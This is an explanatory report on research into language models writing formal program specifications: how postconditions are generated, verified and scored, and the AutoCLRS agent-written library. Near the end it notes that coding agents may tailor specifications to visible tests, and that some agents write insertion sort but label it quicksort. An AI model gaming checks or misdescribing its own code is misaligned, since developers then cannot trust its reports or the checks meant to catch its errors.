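# Can language models turn plain-language intent into formal program specifications? The Microsoft Research work and the dispute around it

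## What a specification is, and two ways it can be wrong

A program specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, in a form that a machine can check. Most software instead has comments and documentation in ordinary language, which no tool can compare directly with the code. Since 2022, Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues at Microsoft Research have studied whether large language models can translate a programmer's plain-language request into a specification. Lahiri calls this translation intent formalization (in earlier papers, user-intent formalization) and argues that it belongs between the request and the code.

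The work is part of Microsoft Research's Trusted AI Assisted Programming project, and two papers report its main experiments on specifications. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had models write checkable conditions for Python and Java functions. Madeline Endres, of the University of Michigan, did this work as a Microsoft intern, and the paper appeared at the FSE software engineering conference in July 2024. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, studied the same problem in Dafny, a language with richer specifications. The central question in both papers is whether a generated specification accepts what the user wanted and rejects what the user did not want.

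### Tests, postconditions and proofs

The simplest specification is a test, which gives the output that a single input should produce. A postcondition is more general. It is a condition relating a function's input and output that must hold whenever the function finishes, whatever the input was. Many functions also need a precondition, which limits the inputs the function has to handle.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 189 programming tasks with specifications, includes a function that removes the element at position k of a list, counting from zero. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition has three clauses: the result is one element shorter, the elements before position k are unchanged, and every later element has moved one place to the left. The input [1,2,3,4,5] with k = 2 meets the precondition, and the output [1,2,4,5]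 meets the postcondition. The output [2,2,4,5] would violate the postcondition because the first element has changed.

Once a condition is written down, someone still has to check that the program obeys it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, distinguishes three ways of checking. A programmer can run tests, which cover finitely many inputs. A programmer can also put the condition into the program as an assertion, a line that the computer evaluates on every run and that raises an error if the condition is false. Or a verifier can try to prove that the program meets its specification on every allowed input. Such a proof usually establishes that, for every input x that satisfies the precondition, if the program finishes on x with output y, then x and y together satisfy the postcondition. Showing that the program finishes requires a separate proof.

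Python has assertions but no verifier of its own. Verification-aware languages, such as Dafny, F* and Verus, have both specifications and a verifier built in. Dafny's compiler can also translate the verified program into Java, Python or several other common languages.

### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A verifier takes the program and the specification as inputs, but not the user's request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with sorting. Suppose the request is to sort a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The verifier will produce a valid proof that it does.

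The same paper includes 182 Dafny examples in which the specification and the plain-language description disagree, and every one passes Dafny's verifier. These examples show that verification does not detect such mismatches. They don't show how often the mismatches occur in practice, because the makers of the underlying benchmark deliberately chose defects that would pass.

They also occur outside benchmarks. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports on security software that AI coding agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada that a prover can analyse. The prover proved all 49,280 required statements, called proof obligations. But in the code for SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula that derives the session keys. The opening handshake still worked because it did not depend on the order of those fields, but the first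 encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The proofs for this module covered only the absence of run-time errors such as overflow, and no clause anywhere stated the order of the fields.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes three steps. Formalization is choosing the definitions. Verification, the only step a verifier performs, is proving the program against them. The missing step is validation, which is assessing whether the definitions capture what somebody wanted.

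### Removing duplicates

The Microsoft papers share a running example, a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. ACL2's *Remove-duplicates*, a function inherited from the language Common Lisp, gives a third answer. Its manual page shows this same list becoming [1,3,2,4], because the function deletes the earlier copy of 2 and keeps the later one.

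The task comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 small Python problems. The original instruction is to "remove all elements that occur more than once" and keep the order of the rest. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) lists even this wording as ambiguous. It also fits the definition in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which calls a request ambiguous when two plausible readings require different outputs on at least one input. On [1,2,3] both readings return the list unchanged, so a test on that list could not tell them apart.

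Suppose the user wants [1,3,4]. Here are three candidate specifications in Python, where `numbers` is the input and `result` the output.

- Equal-count: `len(set(numbers)) == len(set(result))`. The input and the output contain the same number of different values.
- Occurs-once: `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)`. Every number returned occurs exactly once in the input.
- Two-clause: the occurs-once condition, and also `all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)`. Every number that occurs once in the input is returned.

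GPT-4 generated the equal-count and occurs-once conditions in the study by Endres and colleagues. The two-clause version is from Lahiri's 2026 article. Checking each one against four possible outputs gives the following results.

| Specification | [1,3,4] (wanted) | [1,2,3,4] | [] | [1,3,4,4] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-count | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Occurs-once | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
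| Two-clause | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The equal-count condition is wrong for this user because the input has four different values and the wanted answer has three, so a correct program makes the assertion false. It would also be a poor choice for the other reading, since both the unchanged input [1,2,3,2,4] and [5,6,7,8] satisfy it.

The occurs-once condition separates the two readings. It accepts the wanted answer and rejects [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. But as in the sorting example, it also accepts the empty list, because a condition on every member of a list holds automatically when there are no members. A program that always returned the empty list would therefore pass on every input.

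Lahiri's second clause closes that gap by requiring 1, 3 and 4 to appear. The last column is a check made for this report and is not in Lahiri's article. The output [1,3,4,4] satisfies both clauses because each number in it, including the second 4, occurs once in the input, and no required number is missing. A function meant to remove duplicates could therefore add one and still meet its specification. The output [4,3,1] also passes, although the HumanEval wording requires the original order.

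The single line `result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]` rules out all of these, because it leaves only one acceptable output for each input. But that line is almost the program itself, so a user who could not judge the code by reading it would gain little from reading the specification.

### Correct and discriminating

The table shows two kinds of failure. A specification is *correct* if it accepts the behaviour the user intended, and *discriminating* if it rejects behaviour the user did not intend. The [1,3,4] column tests correctness, and the other three columns test discrimination. The equal-count condition is not correct. The occurs-once condition is correct but rejects only one of the three wrong outputs, and the two-clause condition is correct and rejects two. Correctness is, in principle, yes or no, while discrimination comes in degrees. A specification that is both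 correct and fully discriminating is *faithful* to the request.

An incorrect specification rejects a correct program, and an agent that trusts the specification may break the program while trying to fix it. A specification that does not discriminate accepts an incorrect program, possibly with a proof that the program satisfies the specification.

Neither property is worth much alone. As Endres and colleagues point out, the condition `true` is always correct but never useful, because every program satisfies it. The condition `false` rejects every wrong output, but also every right one. A specification can also fail both ways at once. Amster and colleagues examine a contract for a function that should remove the first element of an array. An indexing error makes the contract require the array without its last element instead, so for most arrays it rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong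 one.

The papers use other terms for these properties, "sound" and "complete", but define them in conflicting ways. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" when it does not reject valid implementations and "complete" when it rejects incorrect ones. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, define the terms the other way round, as do Ye and colleagues.

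| Property | Lahiri | Dai and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: accepts what the user intended | sound | complete |
| Discriminating: rejects what the user did not intend | complete | sound |

Each usage has a rationale. A specification can be seen as a set of claims about the right program, which is sound when all the claims are true, or as a gate, which is sound when it lets nothing bad through. But the occurs-once condition is "sound but incomplete" in Lahiri's usage and "complete but unsound" in that of Dai and colleagues, so comparing soundness or completeness scores without checking the definitions could reverse the result. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), for instance, describes some specifications as stricter than necessary yet still sound. Lahiri would call them unsound if they exclude outputs the user would have accepted. A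 score for both properties together means the same thing in either usage. People also call a *verifier* sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. To avoid confusion, the rest of this report uses "correct" and "discriminating" in place of the papers' own terms.

### No oracle except the user

What the user "wanted" in the first table was an assumption. If the user had wanted one copy of each number, the equal-count condition would be correct and the other two would be wrong, even though the list, the Python and any proof would be the same. Whether a specification is correct depends on what someone intended, which the file doesn't contain.

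This is why Lahiri wrote in 2024 that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent, and in 2026 that the user is the only oracle, or independent source of right answers. The 2024 paper uses this same task, removing duplicates, as an example. A Dafny dataset included GPT-4's answers only when Dafny could prove that the program met the specification. GPT-4's specification for this task kept one copy of each value, but the task called for removing every copy of any repeated value.

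Dai and colleagues describe a case that makes it doubtful that agreement among many attempts can replace the user. A HumanEval problem asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but doesn't say what should happen when the word to look for is empty. Among 22 usable specifications from one model, the largest group, 13 of them, required the answer "true" for an example with an empty word, and a group of two required "false". The researchers then had the model write specifications in two purpose-built notations. Eight out of ten required "false" in one notation and all ten required "true" in the other, so the majority answer depended on the notation. Dai and colleagues conclude that the person who wrote the requirement, or the user, has to confirm which reading is right, though that person may well not have thought about empty words until asked.

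Researchers cannot ask a user such questions about every specification a model produces, so they usually take a *reference implementation*, a program they assume to be right, and treat its outputs as the intended ones. To measure discrimination, they add *mutants*, deliberately wrong programs or outputs that a good specification should reject, such as [] and [1,3,4,4] above. The results therefore depend on how well the reference implementation matches what the user intended. If it follows one reading of an ambiguous request, a specification that captures the other reading counts as incorrect, even if a real user would have preferred it.

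## Do generated assertions hold, and do they catch bugs?

Endres and colleagues scored postconditions by running them. Each task in their Python experiment has a plain-language description, a reference implementation and a set of test inputs. They call a postcondition *test-set correct* if it is true for every test input and the reference implementation's output on that input. Full correctness would cover every legal input, so a test-set-correct postcondition can still be wrong on inputs the tests omit.

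The tests came from EvalPlus, which keeps the 164 HumanEval problems but has 775 tests per problem on average. When the researchers labelled 900 postconditions by hand, about 1% had passed the tests but were wrong, all on one problem whose tests missed some negative inputs. More errors would have gone undetected with HumanEval's original, much smaller test sets. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) saw the same effect in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, with 24 newer models on 40 tasks. Adding automatically generated tests exposed wrong conditions that had passed the hand-written tests.

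A model's answers vary between runs, so the study reports *accept@k*, the chance that at least one of k postconditions the model generates for a task is test-set correct. Accept@1 is the share of single answers that are test-set correct.

For discrimination, the researchers ran each correct postcondition against a set of mutants. The *bug-completeness score* is

(number of mutants whose output makes the postcondition false on at least one test input) ÷ (number of mutants).

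If the mutants for the duplicates task returned exactly the three wrong outputs in the earlier table, the occurs-once condition would score one third.

Researchers usually make mutants by changing one or two operators in the reference implementation, such as turning `<` into `<=`. Endres and colleagues argue that such small edits miss many mistakes people make, for instance when they write a different kind of loop or call a different library function. They instead had GPT-3.5 attempt each problem 200 times and kept the attempts that failed a test as "natural" mutants. Some problems yielded few of these, so they also requested 200 deliberately faulty programs per problem. They then dropped any mutant that failed exactly the same tests as another, which left between 4 and 233 per problem, with a median of 55. The deliberate errors were easier to catch, so the natural mutants are the harder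 test.

### Correct or discriminating, depending on the prompt

The experiment covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model with 16 billion parameters. There were four prompts, and each model answered each prompt ten times per problem, for 19,680 postconditions in all. The "base" prompt requested a postcondition for the function, while the "simple" prompt requested one that captured only some aspect of it. Each came with or without the reference code. GPT-4 did best:

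| GPT-4 prompt | Correct per sample (accept@1) | Problems with a correct answer among ten | Natural mutants rejected by a correct postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, description only | 0.77 | 158 of 164 | 0.40 |
| Simple, with reference code | 0.76 | 157 of 164 | 0.47 |
| Base, description only | 0.63 | 144 of 164 | 0.81 |
| Base, with reference code | 0.71 | 150 of 164 | 0.78 |

The paper's introduction reports that GPT-4 produced correct postconditions for up to 96% of problems and that correct ones could reject up to 81% of buggy programs. These figures come from different prompts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 found a correct postcondition for 158 of 164 problems (96%), but the correct postconditions missed most natural mutants. The 81% comes from the base prompt, with which GPT-4 found a correct postcondition for 88% of problems.

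One HumanEval problem shows where the trade-off comes from. The function should replace spaces in a string with underscores, except that a run of more than two spaces becomes a single hyphen. With the base prompt, GPT-4 tried to express all of this in one assertion and got it wrong. With the simple prompt, it asserted only that no spaces remain. That assertion is correct, but a program that deleted the spaces would also pass.

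If an incorrect postcondition counts as useless, the base prompt still looks better. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the share of natural mutants that a single answer usefully rejects, which is about half with the base prompt (0.63 × 0.81) and less than a third with the simple one (0.77 × 0.40). The estimate is rough because the second rate is an average over problems. It also ignores the possibility that a wrong assertion is worse than none.

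The 900 hand-labelled postconditions, which GPT-4 wrote from the simple prompt without reference code, help explain the low scores. Almost half (47%) included a type check, such as `isinstance(return_val, int)`, and these rejected only 14% of natural mutants on average. EvalPlus function headers already give the expected types, and few of the faulty programs returned the wrong type. Arithmetic equalities, such as `return_val[0] == 2 * input_val`, rejected 82% but appeared in only 17.5% of the postconditions. The researchers saw no clear link between a postcondition's category and whether it was correct.

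Adding the reference code to the prompt made no significant difference to correctness for the three models combined. It may have raised discrimination slightly, apparently because more postconditions then reimplemented the function.

### Real bugs in Java

The second experiment used Defects4J, a collection of 835 historical bugs from 17 Java projects. Each entry has the buggy code, the fixed code, and tests that only the fixed code passes. The researchers could use 525 of the bugs, whose fixes changed 840 methods. They requested ten postconditions per method from GPT-4 and StarChat, using only the simple prompt. They counted a postcondition as catching a bug if it passed all the tests on the fixed version and failed at least one on the buggy version.

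| Model and input | Compiles, per sample | Correct, per sample | Bugs caught, of 525 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, comments only | 0.65 | 0.32 | 35 |
| GPT-4, comments and buggy code | 0.73 | 0.39 | 47 |
| StarChat, comments only | 0.25 | 0.11 | 19 |
| StarChat, comments and buggy code | 0.29 | 0.12 | 24 |

Pooling both models and both prompts gives 64 bugs, or 12.2%. No single model and prompt caught more than 9%.

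In one example, GPT-4 used only a method's comments to write an assertion that catches a bug in Apache Commons CLI, a library for command-line programs. The method wraps text to a given width, which its comment describes as the number of characters per line, but the buggy version sometimes produced longer lines. The assertion checks that no line exceeds the width, so a failure also points to the bug's cause.

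Endres and colleagues compared these results with two older tools. The first was TOGA (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2021), which Lahiri helped to develop. It uses neural models to predict what a test should expect, either an exception or a particular result, while a separate program called EvoSuite generates the test inputs. TOGA had found 57 Defects4J bugs, 42 of them among the 525 in the new experiment. The postconditions caught only 5 of those 42. Most of the bugs TOGA found involved exceptions, which the postconditions did not cover. TOGA could not have found 52 of the 64 bugs that the postconditions caught, because no EvoSuite input reached the faulty code.

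The count of 57 bugs also overstates what TOGA's predictions added. *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (Hossain, Filieri and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that for 38 of the bugs, the test input alone crashed the buggy program, with no need for a predicted result.

Daikon, the second tool, runs a program many times and reports conditions that held on every run. The researchers applied it to the buggy code for the 101 bugs that TOGA or the language models had caught. It produced three conditions that separated buggy from fixed code, but two of them only reflected the particular tests that were run. One of those two required a result to be close to 1.0 or 1.5, though the fixed method can return many other positive numbers. Daikon derives its conditions from what the code does, so if the code is wrong on the runs it analyzes, it tends to record the error as a rule. The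 researchers did not run Daikon on the other 424 bugs, so it is unknown whether it would have caught any of them.

All of these counts depend on having the fixed version of the program, which a developer hunting for a bug doesn't have. When an assertion fails, the developer has to work out whether the program or the assertion is wrong. The rates in the Java table suggest that the assertion would often be wrong, since only about half of GPT-4's compiling postconditions held on the fixed code. Endres and colleagues do not report how many false alarms a developer would have to examine for each real bug.

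*Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports how many of TOGA's failing tests revealed real bugs. Of the generated tests that failed on the buggy version, only 0.38% revealed the bug, so a developer would have to check more than 260 failures to find one. The paper also shows that generating the test inputs from the fixed version had raised the number of bugs found by 62%. Neither figure applies directly to GPT-4's postconditions, but the Java experiment similarly relies on knowledge of the bugs, because its tests include some that are known to trigger each one. A postcondition has the advantage that it can stay in the program and check inputs nobody thought to test, while TOGA's assertions apply only to the test they were written for.

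Later models have not clearly done better on real projects. *Breaking the Myth* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) tested models on all 835 Defects4J bugs without showing them the method bodies. GPT-4o's postconditions were correct 44% of the time, and the best model for catching bugs, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, caught 12.7% of them. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested models on 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. It also applied a stricter standard, which required a set of postconditions to reject every mutant. Averaged over prompts with code, comments or both, GPT-5's sets were correct 48% of the time and met the stricter standard 26% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were correct 63% of the time but met the stricter standard only 21% of the time. In a sample of correct but incomplete sets from these two models, 78% of the gaps were weak conditions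 on the return value, a weakness GPT-4 also showed on EvalPlus.

### When the code in the prompt is wrong

GPT-4 caught more Java bugs when it could see the buggy code, probably because the comments were incomplete. But a model that reads faulty code may describe the fault as intended behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with this wrong expectation passes on the faulty code, so an evaluation that rewards passing tests will reward that test.

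Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a verifier in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They collected 1,403 human-written C programs, 500 correct and 903 incorrect, for 500 programming-contest problems. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro received a problem statement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in ACSL, a specification language for C. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. The models ran with thinking mode off, so the results may understate what they can do.

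Withholding the code from the model to prevent copying is impractical. A verifier usually needs *loop invariants*, conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop, and a model can hardly write those for a loop it hasn't seen. On the 500 correct programs, Frama-C verified 9% of specifications when the models saw only the problem statement and function header, 18% when they saw the statement and the full code, and 23% when they saw only the code.

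That ranking rewards copying. One contest problem defines a shape that grows by a ring of cells at each step and asks how many cells the nth shape has. The program correctly returns 2n(n−1)+1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. Given the problem statement as well, it defined the count step by step, as the problem does. This specification is arguably closer to the request, but it failed because Frama-C could not prove that the count equals the formula. If the program's formula had been wrong, a copied postcondition would have passed just as easily.

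For a wrong program, then, a faithful specification should fail verification. Failure alone proves little, since a proof can also fail because the specification is wrong or the verifier runs out of time. The researchers therefore ran each program on up to 40 contest tests with the specification switched on as a run-time check, and used the outcomes to sort the specifications. The results for the 903 wrong programs were:

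| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails verification, classed as faithful | 235 (26%) | 222 (25%) | 219 (24%) |
| Fails verification, but does not match the request | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Passes, because the specification follows the bug | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Passes, because the specification is too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Other (not classifiable) | 303 | 82 | 116 |
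| Invalid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 |

GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid ACSL than the other two models, and its specifications accepted far fewer wrong programs, only 33. In 27 of those cases, the researchers classified the specification as misled by the code. Yet GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications was barely higher than that of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

The "other" class makes that share uncertain. GPT-5.5 tends to write elaborate specifications with auxiliary definitions that the run-time checker often cannot execute, and some of these may be faithful. If all 303 of its "other" specifications were faithful, its share would rise from 26% to 60%. A comparison with human labels, on 50 specifications per model, also suggests that some are. For GPT-5.5, people classed 15 as faithful and 2 as "other", while the automatic method classed 7 as faithful and 13 as "other". Agreement between the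 human and automatic labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.51 and 0.57 for the three models, and between 0.67 and 0.72 without the "other" cases.

The automatic rule is also lenient on specifications that fail verification. It counts them as faithful if they accept fewer than 60% of the wrong runs, no matter how many right runs they reject, so a quarter is a loose estimate. The finding about misled specifications is firmer for GPT-5.5, because people and the automatic method both counted 19 misled and 6 weak specifications in the sample of 50.

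Feeding the verifier's output back to the model helped only a little. Wang and colleagues had the model write a specification from the request alone, then revise it using Frama-C's output and the verdict of a model acting as judge. Across the three models, the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 gained less than the others, and its faithful share peaked after the first round of revision and then fell. When the code is wrong, a faithful specification may rightly fail verification, and a model that keeps revising it to remove the errors can end up describing the bug.

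### Judging the code in ordinary language

A model can also judge code against the request without writing a formal specification. *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2025) has a model work through a program piece by piece and describe in words what must be true at each point. For example, if `x` is a full name, it is a first name after `x = x.split()[0]`. For a loop, an optional step describes the first three passes and has the model generalize from them. The model then reads the program with these descriptions attached and decides whether the code meets the request.

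Wang and colleagues adapted HoarePrompt to C and ran it on 200 correct and 357 incorrect programs from their collection. Using GPT-5.5 without the loop step, HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect programs, was 0.91. The loop step made the results worse for all three models, although it had helped in the original study.

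For GPT-5.5's formal specifications, the paper reports a balanced accuracy of only 0.26, worse than tossing a coin. That number is misleading as a measure of the verifier's verdict, because it matches a calculation over all 1,403 programs that counts a wrong program as accepted whenever it has no specification classed as faithful, even if Frama-C rejected it. If only programs that passed verification count as accepted, GPT-5.5's specifications led to 126 of the 500 right programs and 33 of the 903 wrong ones being accepted, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.61. HoarePrompt is still clearly better, mainly because Frama-C fails to verify about three quarters of the right programs against GPT-5.5's specifications. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, a pass was weak evidence that a program was right, since 73 right programs and 83 wrong ones passed.

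With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt used more than four times as many tokens per program as the basic formal method. It also provides no proof, and no assertion that a programmer could keep in the code and rerun after changing it.

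## Testing specifications that cannot simply be run

Endres and colleagues could score Python postconditions by running them because an expression like `all(...)` goes through a finite list and stops. A postcondition in Dafny or F* can begin with "for all x", where x ranges over every integer, and no computer can try them all. "There exists" is a similar problem because a search for a suitable value may never end if there isn't one. These languages also have *ghost variables*, which exist only for specifications and proofs. A ghost variable might count the comparisons a sorting function makes, for example. The compiler leaves ghost variables out of the finished program, so a run-time check can't read them.

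A verifier can reason about such conditions without running anything, but it isn't obvious what it should check. In the 2024 paper on Dafny, Lahiri considers and rejects verifying the reference implementation against the generated specification, because the empty specification `true` would pass and a proof of anything substantial usually needs extra lemmas and loop invariants. Checking whether the generated specification is logically equivalent to one that an expert wrote is too strict, because a specification that misses one detail would get the same mark as `true`.

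### Replacing the program with its answer

Lahiri's own method needs only tests, each consisting of an input and its correct output. For each test, a script replaces the body of the Dafny method with the known input and output. Dafny then tries to prove that the postcondition holds for those values. Next, the script changes the output to a wrong one and runs Dafny again, and this time the proof should fail.

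The paper states both checks as *Hoare triples*. The triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. The notation φ(x, y) denotes the postcondition on input x and output y.

- Correctness: for every test (i, o), the triple {true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)} holds.
- Discrimination: the score is the share of altered tests (i, o′), where o′ differs from o, for which {true} x := i; y := o′ {φ(x, y)} does not hold.

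The script makes up to five altered outputs per test. It flips a Boolean, moves an integer up or down by a random number from 1 to 10, changes or appends a character in a string, or drops or inserts an array element. This method doesn't need the faulty programs that Endres and colleagues collected, but its errors are cruder than the ones programmers make.

One task in Lahiri's Dafny dataset is to find the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two clauses. The first, `forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`, requires every element of the result to be in both arrays. The second forbids repeats. The dataset's makers had read this specification and labelled it strong. For the inputs [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the shared elements are 4 and 5, and Dafny proves that the output [4,5] satisfies both clauses. The proof correctly fails for [6], since 6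 is not in the second array. But it also succeeds for the incomplete outputs [4] and [5], because neither clause requires the result to include every shared element. The specification scores 0.6, which is consistent with rejecting three of five altered outputs. Replacing `==>` with the two-way `<==>` in the first clause fixes the problem.

The repaired specification still correctly accepts [5,4], because the task doesn't fix an order. This is one reason Lahiri decided against the simpler check of assuming the postcondition and proving that the output must be exactly o. The repaired specification would fail that check because it allows two outputs. The check also gives only a yes or no, so GPT-4's nearly right version would score the same as `true`.

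### Results on 64 specifications

The tool could handle 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. Some of the others failed for mundane reasons, such as a parser that could not read two-dimensional arrays. The remaining failures point to a difficulty with the method itself, since a concrete case can be harder for a verifier than a general theorem.

Recursion is one cause. A specification for counting the `true` values in an array defines the count of the whole array in terms of the count of its tail, and Dafny limits how many times it unfolds such a definition. The limit is high enough for a proof by induction, but a test on a concrete array needs about as many unfoldings as the array has elements. Quantifiers are another cause. To confirm that 97 is prime, the verifier has to check every possible divisor up to 96, and it does not reliably do so without help. Even for the shared-elements test,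 the script has to add redundant assertions about each array position so that Dafny applies the definition of `InArray` there.

Among the 64 specifications, those that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it, with a few exceptions. One weak specification, for a task that counts certain substrings, required only that the count not be negative. The paper does not report an overall rate of agreement between the scores and the labels, or test the 0.66 threshold on other data.

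Besides the shared-elements task, Lahiri found at least two specifications that people had rated too highly. One, for removing the elements of one array from another, had the same one-way implication. The other, for finding the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a result of one million would pass for most lists.

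Three more specifications labelled strong were correct but failed the correctness check because the dataset's makers had miscopied values from the original Python tests. One test, for example, gave the cube of 5 as 25. (The 2024 paper lists three such tasks, though Lahiri's 2026 summary mentions two.) So when a specification and a test conflict, somebody still has to find out which is wrong.

### When a proof fails

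The discrimination score treats a failed proof as evidence that the statement is false. But as with Frama-C, a failed proof only means "unknown", because Dafny may have run out of time or never tried the right value. Treating a true statement as false raises the score, because a wrong output that the specification accepts is counted as rejected.

Lahiri's defence is that the tool scores discrimination only after Dafny has proved the postcondition for all the right outputs. The proof for a changed output differs in a single value, so Dafny could probably complete it too if the postcondition held. The paper calls this a conjecture. It seems reasonable for the shared-elements task, where [4] needs no reasoning that [4,5] didn't. It is less safe when a changed output needs a different value to satisfy a "there exists". Requiring those first proofs also means that the agreement with human labels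 comes from specifications that Dafny can handle easily, and it may not carry over to harder ones.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-authored by Lahiri, drops the assumption. It applies the method to Java and has the verifier try to prove both the condition and its negation for each test. A wrong output counts as rejected only if the verifier proves the negation. If it proves neither, the test is left out of the score.

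They also examined an older score that changes the program's code and counts every failed verification as a detected error. On 55 specifications, only 27% of its detections came from a postcondition that ruled out the faulty program. Another 32% were timeouts, and most of the rest were other verification failures in the changed code. The older score requires re-verifying whole programs, which involves harder proofs than Lahiri's method, so these percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for the 2024 results. It still correlated better with human ratings of those 55 specifications than the new score did (a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.45). Counting failed verifications may therefore be good enough for ranking specifications, even when most of the failures have causes other than the postcondition ruling out the faulty program.

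*Spec-Harness* also covers preconditions, which the 2024 method ignores. Preconditions matter for Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and keeps whatever the verifier doesn't refute. In about 91% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid test input, so the postcondition could not fail. Misu and colleagues tested 14,934 verified specifications from six language models and two older tools. Only 36% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and also rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

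### Small proofs about an agent-written library

By 2026 there was much more specification to check. That March, Swamy's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* described AutoCLRS, a library of 52 algorithms and data structures from a standard textbook. AI agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of it in F* and Pulse, an extension for programs that modify memory. The library has more than 100,000 lines, including roughly 5,000 lines of specifications that a person would need to read.

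Some early specifications required almost nothing. The first one for Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm ensured little more than that the distance from the starting point to itself is at most zero. A later version required each computed distance to be no greater than the true one, so a program could satisfy it by returning zeros. Swamy criticised the Dijkstra specifications about a dozen times before they were satisfactory. Reviewing agents missed at least one blunder that Swamy then noticed, a pointless check at the end of the algorithm.

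In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (April), Swamy and Lahiri had agents write a short test program for each algorithm. The test calls the verified function on a small input and must prove from the function's specification alone that the output is the expected one. The insertion sort test sorts [3,1,2] and proves that the array now contains [1,2,3]. The proof needs a short lemma showing that no other arrangement of those numbers is sorted.

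This is close to the check that Lahiri rejected as a metric in 2024, but a yes-or-no result is enough to find gaps. It also has an advantage over counting failed proofs, because a passing test proves that the specification determines the answer on that input.

The tests exposed gaps in 8 algorithms. One was in a hash table with a fixed number of slots, where inserting a key returns true or false to show whether it succeeded. The specification defined what happens in each case, but not when insertion is allowed to fail, so a function that always returned false would have met it. The agent writing the test encountered this gap when it tried to insert a key into an empty table and then look it up. It could not prove that the insertion would succeed, so it had to add a branch for failure. After the repair, the test could prove that the insertion succeeds and the search finds the key.

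The specification of Prim's algorithm had a more serious gap. The algorithm should find a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a graph. The test used a triangle with edges of weight 1, 2 and 3, where the answer is the two lighter edges. The test could not prove this because the postcondition described only the sizes of the output arrays and a few boundary values. A separate lemma was meant to supply the rest, but it assumed too much to be usable. An AI-written catalogue of the library in March had still listed "spanning tree" among the things this specification proved. The agents needed several rounds to strengthen the specification and complete the proof.

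The agents judged the other 44 algorithms to have precise specifications. Swamy and Lahiri reviewed the tests and found them useful, but they warn against taking 44 as an accurate count, since a test on three elements can easily miss a flaw in a specification.

They also warn that agents may fit a specification to its tests. For example, a sorting specification that covered only three-element lists would pass the test above. The gaps they saw were ordinary cases of incomplete specifications, but they suggest hiding the tests from the agents that write the specifications.

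Misu and colleagues did something similar in Java. Their coding agents could see *Spec-Harness* scores from one set of tests while they worked, and were then graded on a second set. With this feedback, the share of tasks on which OpenAI's Codex reached 0.75 for both correctness and discrimination rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. The gains therefore carried over to unseen tests, although both sets came from the same generator. Claude Code's share rose from 52% to 62% on the first benchmark, but the share of its specifications that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74%, because stronger specifications are harder to prove.

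Small tests also miss problems unrelated to any single output. *On Abstraction & Rubrics*, a later chapter of the F* tutorial, points out that four sorting algorithms in AutoCLRS had subtly different specifications, which gave reviewers much more to read. It proposes one shared specification that every sorting function must meet. That specification still cannot distinguish quicksort from insertion sort, and the tutorial reports that agents sometimes write insertion sort and label it quicksort.

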